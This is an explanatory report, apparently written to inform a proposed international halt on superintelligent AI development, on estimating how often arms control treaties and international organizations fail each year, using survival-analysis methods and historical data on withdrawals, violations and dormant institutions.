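# Estimating the yearly failure rate of international restraint agreements from the historical record

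## What a yearly failure rate is and how it is calculated

A restraint regime is an international agreement, with its rules and institutions, under which states refrain from building, testing, spreading or using something. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere still stands, while the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew. The yearly failure rate of such agreements is the chance that one still standing at the start of a year fails during that year. Medical statisticians and engineers have long used such rates, and political scientists have borrowed their methods to study how long treaties, peace settlements and international organizations last.

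The yearly failure rate matters for AI because some proposed agreements would have to hold for a very long time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The authors belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that regards such AI as an extinction risk. They expect the halt to last "potentially decades" and want it to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They concede that it might fail sooner, through a covert state project or a country that never joined, and that the success of their safeguards is hard to predict. How likely is such an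 agreement to fail in any one year, and can that be estimated from past agreements?

### Hazard, survival and exposure

The technical name for a yearly failure rate is the hazard rate. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey (2010), in *Event History Methods*, define it through two other quantities. The survivor function S(t) is the probability that a case lasts at least until time t, and the density f(t) describes how failures spread over time. The hazard is the ratio of the two:

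h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Dividing by S(t) restricts the rate to agreements that have survived so far. If 100 agreements face a hazard of 2% a year, about two fail in the first year. By the start of the thirtieth year about 56 remain, so only a little over one is expected to fail that year, although the hazard is still 2%.

To last t years an agreement must get through every one of them, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of getting through each year. If the hazard h is the same every year, that product is

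S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A later section covers whether the hazard stays the same as an agreement ages. A constant rate is the natural place to start, and it is enough to show why small differences in the rate matter.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
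| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |

An observer could watch one agreement for several years without being able to tell whether its yearly failure rate was 1% or 5%, but the difference is large over decades. An agreement has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 years at a 1% rate and about an 8% chance at 5%. Half of all agreements would still stand after 69 years at 1%, but after only 13 or 14 years at 5%. An error of a few percentage points in the yearly rate is therefore enough to change whether a plan that depends on an agreement is plausible.

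Estimating the rate from history takes a count of failures and a measure of exposure, which is the total time during which a failure could have shown up. The basic estimate divides one by the other:

yearly rate = failures / years at risk

Four failures in 200 agreement-years give a failure rate of 2% a year. If the hazard is constant, it makes no difference whether the 200 agreement-years come from ten agreements followed for 20 years each or four followed for 50 years each.

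Some datasets count membership-years rather than agreement-years. One membership-year is one state belonging to one treaty or organization for one year. A rate of 1% per membership-year means that a given member has a 1% chance of leaving in a year. In a treaty with 100 members, that implies about one departure a year, and the treaty may survive all of them, so this rate is not directly comparable to a rate per agreement-year.

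### Agreements that have not ended yet

Many of the agreements in any historical list are still in force. An analyst knows that these lasted at least until the end of the study, but not when they will end. Statisticians call this right censoring.

Suppose the record holds three agreements. A fishing moratorium collapsed after 10 years, a missile treaty ended after 20, and a test ban has stood for 60 years and continues. That makes two failures in 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 agreement-years of exposure, so the estimated failure rate is 2/90, or 2.2% a year. The test ban correctly adds 60 years to the exposure but no failure, because it has lasted that long without failing. Dropping it as unfinished would leave two failures in 30 years, a rate of 6.7%. Treating it as having ended on the last day of the study would count a failure that did not happen, giving three failures in 90 years, or 3.3%.

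*Surviving a Civil War* (Whetten, 2018) handles such cases in the same way. It compares statistical methods on a dataset of 79 peace agreements between governments and rebels. The data follow each agreement for up to five years. Any agreement that lasts longer is right-censored, meaning that it contributes five years of exposure and no failure, regardless of what happened to it later.

A similar rule applies to the start of a treaty's exposure. If a dataset opens in 1970 and includes a treaty signed in 1950, that treaty should add exposure only from 1970 onwards. If it had collapsed in 1960, it would not be in the dataset, so the analyst could not have seen it fail in its first twenty years. This is called delayed entry.

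Averaging the lifetimes of only the agreements that ended, and taking the reciprocal, overestimates the failure rate. In the example, the two agreements that ended lasted 15 years on average, which gives 1/15, or 6.7% a year, three times the proper estimate. This method leaves out the test ban's 60 years, two thirds of all the exposure. Completed lifetimes are short partly because the agreements that last longest may still be in force. A treaty signed 20 years ago can be included in the average only if it lasted less than 20 years, and if it is going to last 80, it will not be included for another 60 years.

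*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts 561 intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815, of which 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23 years. Inverting that average gives a failure rate of 4.3% a year, which is too high because it leaves out the years that surviving organizations have lasted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns in a footnote against computing life expectancy from ages at death, since the surviving organizations could in theory last for centuries. Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, eleven were still operating in 2015, each at least 115 years old, and the 23-year average includes none of those years. As a rough check, suppose the 343 survivors had also existed for an average of only 23 years. Total exposure would then be 561 × 23, or about 12,900 organization-years, and 218 deaths over that exposure come to 1.7%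 a year. This is only an illustration, and a proper estimate would add up the organizations' actual ages.

### Few failures, or none

Restraint regimes are rare, and a careful list of those that resemble an AI agreement may contain two or three failures, or none. With counts that small, chance strongly affects the estimate.

The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures when failures arrive independently at a steady rate. With a yearly rate λ and T years of exposure, the probability of exactly k failures is

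P(k) = e^(−λT) (λT)^k / k!

Let the true rate be 2% and the exposure 50 years, so that the expected number of failures is one. The model gives a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. An analyst dividing failures by years would accordingly report 0%, 2%, 4% or something higher, all from the same underlying rate. (Strictly, λ is a continuous rate and the probability of failing within a year is 1 − e^(−λ), but at 5% this changes the answer only to 4.9%.)

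Zero is the awkward case. Dividing no failures by 50 years gives a hazard of exactly zero, which would mean that the agreement can never fail, and nobody believes that on the strength of 50 years. Bayesian estimation avoids the problem by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes belief about the rate before the data come in, and then updating it. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule for choosing priors when the analyst wants to assume little. One attraction of the rule is that it leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst describes the problem by the failure rate or by its inverse, the mean lifetime. For a Poisson rate it gives a prior density proportional to 1/√λ. After k failures in T years, the updated distribution is a gamma distribution with shape k + 0.5 and rate T, and its mean is

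estimated rate = (k + 0.5) / T

The prior in effect adds half a failure and no years of exposure. With 20 failures in 1,000 years, this raises the estimate only from 2% to 2.05%. With the three invented agreements, which had two failures in 90 years, it raises the estimate from 2.2% to 2.8%. The full distribution is more informative than its mean here, because its central 90% runs from about 0.6% to 6.2% a year. An agreement would probably last 50 years at the lowest rate in that range and almost certainly would not at the highest, and two failures in 90 years are compatible with both.

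For a single agreement that has stood for 50 years without failing, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/50, or 1% a year. About 3.8% a year serves as an upper limit, because 95% of the distribution's probability lies below it.

Medical statistics has a better-known answer to the same problem, the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no recorded complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. If each year counts as one case, 50 years without a failure give a limit of 6%. At a yearly rate λ, the chance of no failure in T years is e^(−λT). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, which rounds to 3. At a yearly rate of 6%, 50 years without a failure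 would therefore have about a 5% chance of occurring.

So the same 50 years yield a bound of 3.8% or 6%, and numerically the whole gap comes from the prior. Jeffreys's density rises steeply towards zero, which gives more weight to low rates. If the analyst replaces it with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, the 95% bound becomes 2.996/T, which is the rule of three, and the mean estimate doubles to 2%. The two bounds also differ in meaning. The rule of three is based on how surprising the data would be at a given rate and needs no prior, whereas the Jeffreys bound is based on how likely the rate is to be low, given the data and a chosen prior. At a hazard of 3.8%, an agreement would have about a 15% chance of lasting 50 years, so its survival would not be remarkable. After 50 years without a failure, the Jeffreys bound excludes a 5% hazard and the rule of three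 does not, and the evidence is too thin to settle the question.

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe the rule of three as a worst case and propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when nothing has happened. For 50 years that is 0.8%, close to the Jeffreys figure, though they derive it differently, by minimizing the largest expected error. They add that pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several worst-case probabilities. This matters for agreements because a survival calculation multiplies the yearly chance of survival by itself many times. The chance of lasting another 50 years is under 5% if the yearly failure rate is 6%, but about 60% if the rate is 1%. An analyst who used the 6% upper limit out of caution would therefore conclude that an agreement with no failures in 50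 years was very likely to fail in the next 50.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* presses the same complaint further. Supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, as the Jeffreys and flat priors have just done, and conservative bounds can backfire in later calculations. The paper's advice is that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to put all the available information into the prior. For an agreement that might mean starting from the record of similar ones. If these suggested about 2% a year, and the analyst gave that belief the weight of one failure in 50 years, then 50 further years without failure would bring the estimate to 1/100, or 1%, with a 95% bound of 3%. The method is sound, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of similar agreements, which is where much of the disagreement about AI will lie. The Jeffreys formula has the merit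 that anyone can check it and nobody can tune it. It makes a sensible default provided that its upper bound travels with it. (How to carry the uncertainty through a forecast of several decades is a matter for a later section.)

### Kaplan–Meier curves and Cox models

A single rate doesn't show when failures happen. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier introduced in 1958, shows this without assuming a constant hazard. The curve starts at 100% and steps down at each failure, when the analyst multiplies its current value by the share of cases that survived, counting only those still under observation at that age. In the invented record, one of three agreements fails at year 10, so the curve falls to two thirds. One of the remaining two fails at year 20, so it falls to one third and stays there. Suppose the record also includes a fourth agreement, signed 15 years ago and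 still in force. This agreement is censored, meaning that it counts only for the years it has been observed. It is among the four at risk at year 10 but is not counted at year 20, so the curve falls first to three quarters and then to three eighths. The curve is weakest at its right-hand end, where a long flat stretch may be based on only one or two old agreements.

The Cox model is a tool for comparison. It assumes that each case has the hazard

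h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard common to all cases and the x's are characteristics such as the number of members or the subject of the treaty. Studies usually report the hazard ratio, exp(b). A ratio of 2 for some feature means that agreements with it face twice the hazard of otherwise similar agreements without it, at every age. Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey recommend the model to social scientists because it leaves h₀(t) unspecified, so that nobody has to guess the shape of the hazard over time. They also insist on testing the assumption that the ratio stays fixed as cases age. The model's convenience has a price for the present purpose: a hazard ratio is not a yearly rate. Doubling a 2% hazard cuts the chance of lasting 50 years from 36% to 13%, but the 2% has to come from somewhere else.

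### Failures that arrive together

The Poisson model and the simpler survival methods treat failures as independent, so that the end of one agreement makes the end of another no more likely. This assumption often fails in international politics. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, one organization died between 1900 and 1909, and eight died between 1910 and 1919, about 19% of those then in existence. Mortality rose again in the 1930s and 1940s, so the peaks coincide with the two World Wars and the Great Depression. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, she names outside shocks as a leading factor in such deaths.

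Dependence between agreements makes a record look more informative than it is. Suppose ten arms agreements have each stood for 50 years. An analyst who treats them as independent has 500 agreement-years without a failure, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.1% a year and an upper bound of about 0.4%. But suppose a rupture between the same two governments would end all ten. The record then contains only 50 years of observation of that risk, however many treaties the two governments signed, and the estimate rises to 1% a year with an upper bound of 3.8%. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would depend on one such relationship, between the United States and China.

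Researchers can partly correct for cases that are not independent. The dataset Whetten uses originally held 353 event records, but they all concerned the same 79 agreements, so he analyzes the 79 to avoid inflating the sample. Even these are not fully independent, since ten involve the government of Chad. To account for such clusters, he fits a shared frailty model, a version of the Cox model that multiplies the hazard of every case in a group by a common unobserved factor. However, estimating how much that factor varies requires a fair number of groups. Treaties that depend on the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia are close to a single group, and the two sides have not fought a war with each other since 1945.

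## What counts as failure: withdrawal, expiry, violation and empty survival

The estimated yearly failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, has apparently never lost a member. Yet the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for about the first 17 years of its membership. The convention has therefore lasted half a century if only withdrawal counts as failure, but it failed on its first day if a violation by a member also counts.

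Agreements can fail in at least seven ways, some of which are much easier to see and to date than others.

| Way of failing | What happens | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A state lawfully leaves | A public notice and an effective date |
| Expiry | The agreement reaches the end date in its own text | A date known from the start |
| Replacement | The parties put a new agreement in place of the old one | Two texts, whose overlap is a matter of judgement |
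| Collective termination | All the parties agree to end it | A joint decision, usually dated |
| Open violation | A party breaks the rules without hiding it | The conduct itself, though the party may dispute the law |
| Secret violation | A party breaks the rules while claiming to keep them | Nothing, until an inspection, a leak or a defector |
| Survival on paper | States stop acting on the agreement but nobody ends it | A slow decline with no clear date |

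### The law of exit and breach

The general rules on ending treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which fills gaps in individual agreements. A state may leave as the agreement provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. It may also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed, although international law construes that excuse narrowly. If an agreement has no exit provision, the presumption under Article 56 is that no party may leave, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes this article as an uneasy compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of its drafters, had proposed a list of treaties that should bind indefinitely if they had no exit provision, and the list included disarmament treaties.

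Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause. The 1963 test ban introduced the "supreme interests" clause, and most later treaties include it. It lets a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardized its country's supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice under the test ban, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention, and six months' notice under the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention also require it to explain the events to the UN Security Council. A state can therefore lawfully leave most arms control treaties within six months.

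Even a formal withdrawal can be hard to code. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, suspended the announcement, and declared in 2003 that it had left. The other parties have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid. The usual count of 191 members, given by BusinessWorld (2026), includes North Korea, and the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still discusses the country under the NPT heading.

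A bilateral treaty ends if either party withdraws. A multilateral treaty normally continues for the remaining parties, and under the Vienna rules it continues even if membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless its text says otherwise. An agreement can therefore remain in legal force after it has collapsed in practice. The United States withdrew in 2018 from the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, Iran at first kept to the limits and then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified, yet six years after the withdrawal the deal had not fully dissolved. A dataset of legal endings would have shown no failure in 2018. But the United States was a pivotal party, meaning a state whose exit or violation would by itself end the restraint in practice, so 2018 is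 the better date for the failure.

The Vienna Convention also allows parties to suspend or terminate a treaty in response to a "material" breach, which it defines as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a bilateral treaty, a material breach by one side entitles the other to suspend or terminate. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, either towards the offender alone or among all parties. Unanimity is not required for suspension in treaties where one state's breach radically changes the position of every other party. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and any other party to one may suspend its own obligations. A violation can therefore lead to a lawful suspension or termination a few years later, and an analyst who records both as failures will count the same failure twice.

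An agreement can expire or be replaced without anyone breaking a promise. A treaty that promised ten years of restraint and delivered them has arguably succeeded, but it would still fail anyone who needed restraint in year eleven. An analyst studying whether states keep their word can treat expiry as censoring, while one studying how long restraint lasts would count expiry without a successor as a lapse. The length of the original term is also not a reliable sign of intent. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko used survival analysis to argue that formal treaties signal more commitment than executive agreements because they last longer, but Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputes that longer duration implies greater commitment.

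Replacement can look like withdrawal. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to push other countries into the more demanding agreement that created the World Trade Organization. Counting these withdrawals as two defections from free trade would record the opposite of what happened. A sensible rule is to treat the old and new treaties as one continuous spell if the main obligation carried over without a gap.

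### Why exit and breach need separate counts

Political scientists often use the game-theory term "defection" for both withdrawal and violation. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that this confuses two different acts. A state that withdraws has to announce it, whereas a state that cheats usually hides it. Because withdrawal is lawful, the remaining parties have no right to the retaliation that treaty law permits after a breach, and they cannot take the departing state to the treaty's own tribunal for ceasing to comply. But a state that withdraws can no longer send delegates or help write future rules, while a state that cheats still can.

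Withdrawal and violation can also involve different people within a state. In the United States, on the conventional view, the president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress, but Congress can put the country in breach by refusing to pay for what the treaty requires. The effect on reputation is less clear. A state that withdraws properly shows some respect for the rules, and its reputation may suffer little. But Helfer concedes that abandoning a large package of obligations can do more lasting damage than breaking one of them.

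Helfer accepts that when the stakes are highest, powerful countries will punish a state for leaving a treaty, whatever the law says. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that leaving the NPT did not get a country "off the hook" with the Security Council. When the stakes are lower, punishment is rarer than one might expect. American law authorizes trade sanctions against countries that defy international whaling rules, including those that have left the whaling convention, but by 2005 the United States had never imposed them on a whaling state because of their cost and its wider diplomatic interests.

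Exit and violation are partly substitutes, which matters for estimating failure rates. Helfer asks why any government would leave a treaty publicly if it could cheat secretly with little risk of detection. He also describes easy exit clauses as a safety valve for states that would otherwise become habitual violators. If he is right, a treaty with weak inspections may have few exits because governments can cheat without leaving. A low exit rate would then be a sign that the treaty is easy to cheat on, rather than a sign of compliance.

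Withdrawal is also often temporary. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organization's treaty provided for exit. All of them returned within a few years, and the organizations agreed to describe the episodes as pauses in participation. In a 2026 article for Good Authority, a political science website, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas report that half of the countries that withdraw from international organizations eventually rejoin them. They recommend treating exit as a process that includes the threat, the announcement, the waiting period and the effective date. Many threats never lead to an exit. A two-year absence may hardly matter to a trade body, but it could be long enough to finish a weapon or train a dangerous AI system, so any lapse from a restraint agreement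 should count as a failure, even if the state later returns.

The practical answer is to keep a separate count for each cause and then add them. If each agreement leaves the sample at its first failure, the yearly rates for the separate causes sum to the overall rate:

h(total) = h(exit) + h(expiry) + h(violation) + …

Suppose a record of 200 agreement-years contains two withdrawals by pivotal parties, one expiry without a successor and three serious violations, each in a different agreement. The rates are 1%, 0.5% and 1.5%, and the total is 3% a year. A study that counted only withdrawals would report a third of that. Separate rates also help when a new agreement differs from the old ones. An estimate for a treaty with no end date could omit the 0.5% for expiry, although its parties might withdraw more often than parties to a fixed-term treaty.

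### Agreements that survive on paper

Some agreements have no failure date because nobody bothers to end them. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such organizations zombies. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), she examined 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organization as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organizations omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she estimated how much the members would have traded with one another without any agreement, given their size, distance and shared history. If they traded less than that, she counted the organization as a zombie. About 52% of the organizations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Counting the zombies as failures would raise the failed share from 10% to 48%.

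Standard datasets miss most cases of empty survival. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, held no full meeting between 1994 and 2012, but one widely used dataset records it simply as existing. It also lists an organization of Central American states as existing continuously until 1992, although the organization had folded in 1973 during the conflict between El Salvador and Honduras.

The zombie category has its own weaknesses. Trade depends on much besides an organization's work, and measuring trade misses success at anything else. The West African economic community ECOWAS, for example, never liberalized much trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, proposed four states (life, stagnation, change and decline), which analysts would assign by comparing an organization's meetings and outputs with its own past. She warns that busy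 organizations may achieve little and that dormancy can be useful, because a dormant body keeps its legal authority and can be revived easily. For example, an analyst would have been wrong to declare the European body that administered Marshall Plan aid dead in 1958. It stagnated in the late 1950s when the money ran out, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

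Restraint regimes need yet another test, which is whether states still refrain from something they could otherwise do. Gray's 2018 measure applies only to organizations with a secretariat, and she notes that treaties without one would need other criteria. Leaving a treaty in force takes almost no effort, so its survival alone shows little. The minutes of its meetings are also weak evidence of restraint. The 1963 test ban has no secretariat and holds no regular meetings, but it is working, because its parties do not explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere. The NPT's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, and Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026), in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, report that the 2026 conference failed too. That is stagnation by any count of outputs, yet nearly all the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states still have no nuclear weapons.

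### The Biological Weapons Convention under several definitions

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for 51 years, since March 1975, and no state appears to have withdrawn from it. The Soviet Union was a party from the first day, but by then it was already expanding its biological weapons work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspectors and no formal process for verifying compliance, and as Wasil and colleagues recount, defectors exposed the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

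The table uses the previous section's estimate, which adds half a failure to the count and divides by the exposure. The convention has averaged well over 100 members, so its exposure is more than 5,000 membership-years.

| Definition of failure | Failures | Exposure | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The convention ends | 0 | 51 agreement-years | 1.0% per agreement-year |
| A member withdraws | 0 | Over 5,000 membership-years | Under 0.01% per membership-year |
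| A great power violates it, dated from the start of the violation | 1 | None | No finite rate |
| The same violation, dated from Yeltsin's admission | 1 | 17 agreement-years | 8.8% per agreement-year |
| The same violation, with the convention still counted as at risk afterwards | 1 | 51 agreement-years | 2.9% per agreement-year |

One treaty cannot support any of these rates firmly, but the differences between them are instructive. The withdrawal row is weaker evidence of stability than its enormous number of membership-years suggests, because membership-years in small states that never wanted biological weapons are a poor guide to what a great power will do. The Soviet Union had no reason to withdraw, since it could stay in the treaty and keep both its weapons programme and its reputation. Helfer's argument would lead us to expect this pattern from a treaty without verification.

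Whether a party is pivotal depends on what the agreement is for. The Soviet violation did not end restraint everywhere. The United States had given up its offensive programme before the convention took effect and did not restart it, so in that sense the Soviet Union was not pivotal. But if the aim was that no great power should have biological weapons, the convention failed at once. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, so a single successful violation would defeat it. Of the definitions in the table, violation dated from when it began matches that aim most closely.

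### How often states break their promises

Nobody has compiled a complete record of violations to match the records of withdrawals. Alliances are the best-measured promises because war tests them publicly. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell compared what allies did in wars between 1816 and 1944 with the specific obligations in their treaties. Earlier work had suggested that allies honoured their commitments only about a quarter of the time, largely because it expected every ally to fight in every war. Many treaties promised less, such as neutrality or help only against a named enemy. States kept their promises 74.5% of the time when judged by what their treaties required.

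Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), extended the analysis to 2003 with updated data and found that states kept about 50% of their alliance commitments in war. The figure was 66% for the years up to 1944 and only 22% for the later period. The revised data therefore account for part of the difference from the earlier estimate, but most of it comes from the later period. This does not prove that allies have become less trustworthy, because a country planning an attack has good reason to avoid victims whose allies will fight. Reliable alliances may therefore never be tested, and the wars that do occur over-represent weak ones.

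These figures are also rates per test, not per year. If a test comes once every 20 years on average, the yearly failure rate is about 1.25% if states break 25% of promises when tested, and 2.5% if they break 50%. An agreement that constrains a state every day, as a halt on AI research would, may face tests far more often than a defence pact.

The laws of war are closer to restraint, since they forbid armies from doing things that might help them win. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) uses data on twentieth-century interstate wars. The data rate how each side treated each opponent, on a four-level scale, in nine areas such as prisoners of war, the bombing of cities and chemical weapons. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. One side's conduct was a strong predictor of the other's, and the link was closer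 if both had ratified the relevant treaty. One violation therefore makes another more likely, and the chance of a second violation after a first may be much higher than any average rate. Like the alliance figures, Morrow's scores cover only conduct during wars, so they do not provide a failure rate per year of peace.

The nearest thing to a regular record of compliance with arms control agreements is the report that the US State Department sends to Congress each year, which reviews the United States' own conduct as well as that of other states. The U.S. State Department (2024) explains that it relies on evidence from the intelligence agencies and on contacts with other governments, and that the Director of National Intelligence must concur. Few other bodies have comparable access to secret information, but the report is the judgement of one party, which is often a rival of the state it is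 judging. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that one edition offered little evidence for its accusations while the administration was itself leaving arms control agreements.

The U.S. State Department report's coverage makes it a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. According to the 2023 edition, it covers only agreements in which the United States takes part, so it omits the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Coverage also changes from year to year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared the 2018 and 2019 editions and found that the 2019 edition added country profiles under the Biological Weapons Convention, where only Russia had appeared before. A count of country entries over time would therefore show a sudden rise in suspicion that came from a change in reporting.

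Its findings also mix violations that differ greatly in seriousness. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, because it refused to reschedule inspections and had not attended the treaty's consultative commission. A month later Russia suspended its participation. Both countries said they would still stay within the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could fully check the other without inspections. The limits may have held until the treaty expired in 2026, even though its verification system had stopped working three years earlier. A dataset needs at least two codes for such a case, one for breaching the main limit and one for breaching the verification rules.

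### Detection delay

A withdrawal is public on the day it happens, whereas a secret violation enters the record only when someone finds it. Iran began secret nuclear weapons work in the late 1990s, and an exiled opposition group exposed its hidden facilities in 2002. The Soviet biological weapons programme took much longer to expose. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions in 1980. The programme's first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

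Delay biases the estimated rate downwards in two ways. Violations that are still secret are missing from the count of failures, and violations that analysts date by their discovery leave false years of compliance in the exposure. The missing share is largest for young agreements. Suppose violations begin at a steady rate and stay hidden for ten years on average, with the same chance of discovery each year. If d is the yearly discovery rate, here 0.1, the share of all violations that have come to light after T years is

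share found = 1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

Twenty years into an agreement, observers know of about 57% of the violations that have occurred by then, and after 50 years they know of about 80%. If the true rate were 2% a year, a 20-year-old agreement would appear to have a rate of 1.1%. The calculation optimistically assumes that every violation is eventually discovered.

Recorded violations are therefore a lower bound on the true number, provided that the recorded ones are real, and sometimes they are not. In 2003 the United States went to war partly on the claim that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programmes, and inspectors afterwards found none. A reliable dataset would include only violations that the offender has acknowledged or that independent inspectors have confirmed. It would list the year each violation began, or a range of years where the start is uncertain. These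 rules would exclude a larger share of recent violations, so the last decade or two of any such record will look better than it was.

### Durability and effect

An agreement may last, and its members may obey it, without changing what anyone does. States often join treaties that require only what they already intended to do, so a low failure rate is not evidence that an agreement works. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a synthesis by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), is the largest attempt to measure whether treaties work. The team searched about 24,000 records, one member told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*), and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. They pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. There was no measurable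 progress on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs or security, according to *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by the team's own research group, the Global Strategy Lab.

The security result calls for some caution. Researchers usually measure a treaty's effect by comparing states that joined with states that did not, or the years before with the years after. A ban that nearly every state has joined leaves few outsiders for comparison, and nobody can observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the NPT. A study in such conditions can miss a real effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes that some practitioners think arms control does little to restrain adversaries and restrains American forces too much, while many others value it for transparency and predictability.

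Hoffman and colleagues did find one feature that negotiators can choose and that might make treaties more effective: enforcement mechanisms. These could raise or lower the failure rate. They deter some violations, but they also make membership more burdensome for a state that wants to do what the treaty forbids, which gives it a reason to withdraw openly. A treaty that requires little and has no verification avoids both problems and may last for a very long time. If many of the long-lived treaties in the record are of that kind, their failure rate is a poor guide to an agreement that would make states give up something they badly want.

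## How often states leave treaties and international organizations

Withdrawal is the best-documented way for an agreement to fail because it is public. Three datasets count withdrawals, two from treaties and one from international organizations. Their headline figures use different denominators, so they must be converted to rates per membership-year before they can be compared. The converted rates range from about 0.03% to 0.2%.

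### Exits from treaties

Helfer made the first systematic count of treaty exits, using the records of the UN and other bodies that register treaties. Between 1945 and 2004, states gave 1,547 notices of exit from multilateral treaties and ratified such treaties 32,021 times. States therefore reversed roughly 4.8% of ratifications, which is a total for the sixty years, not a yearly rate.

A yearly rate requires an estimate of how long the average ratification had been at risk by the end of 2004. If states had ratified treaties at an even pace since 1945, the answer would be 30 years. If the pace had risen steadily from nothing, it would be 20. Taking 25 years as a compromise gives

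32,021 × 25 ≈ 800,000 membership-years

1,547 / 800,000 ≈ 0.19% per membership-year

With 30 years the rate is 0.16%, and with 20 it is 0.24%. As a check, Helfer's own chart shows the exits in each five-year period as a percentage of all ratifications since 1945. In ten of the twelve periods the figure is between 0.5% and 1.3%, or 0.1% to 0.26% a year. The other two periods, at 2.2% and 4.9%, seem to be the earliest ones. Their figures are high partly because Helfer counts exits from treaties dating back to 1900 but only ratifications from 1945 onwards. The same mismatch makes the 0.19% rate somewhat too high.

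These rates are low even though exits are frequent in absolute terms. Helfer found that, since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. That is about 36 exits a year out of tens of thousands of memberships.

The exits were unevenly spread. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost at least one member. If 1,547 exits had fallen at random on these treaties, about a quarter of them would have. Part of the difference arises because some treaties have far more members than others and some of the exits were from older treaties. But Helfer also infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their parties, who then leave as a group. The average rate of 0.19% may therefore describe hardly any treaty, since most have a rate near zero and a few have a much higher one.

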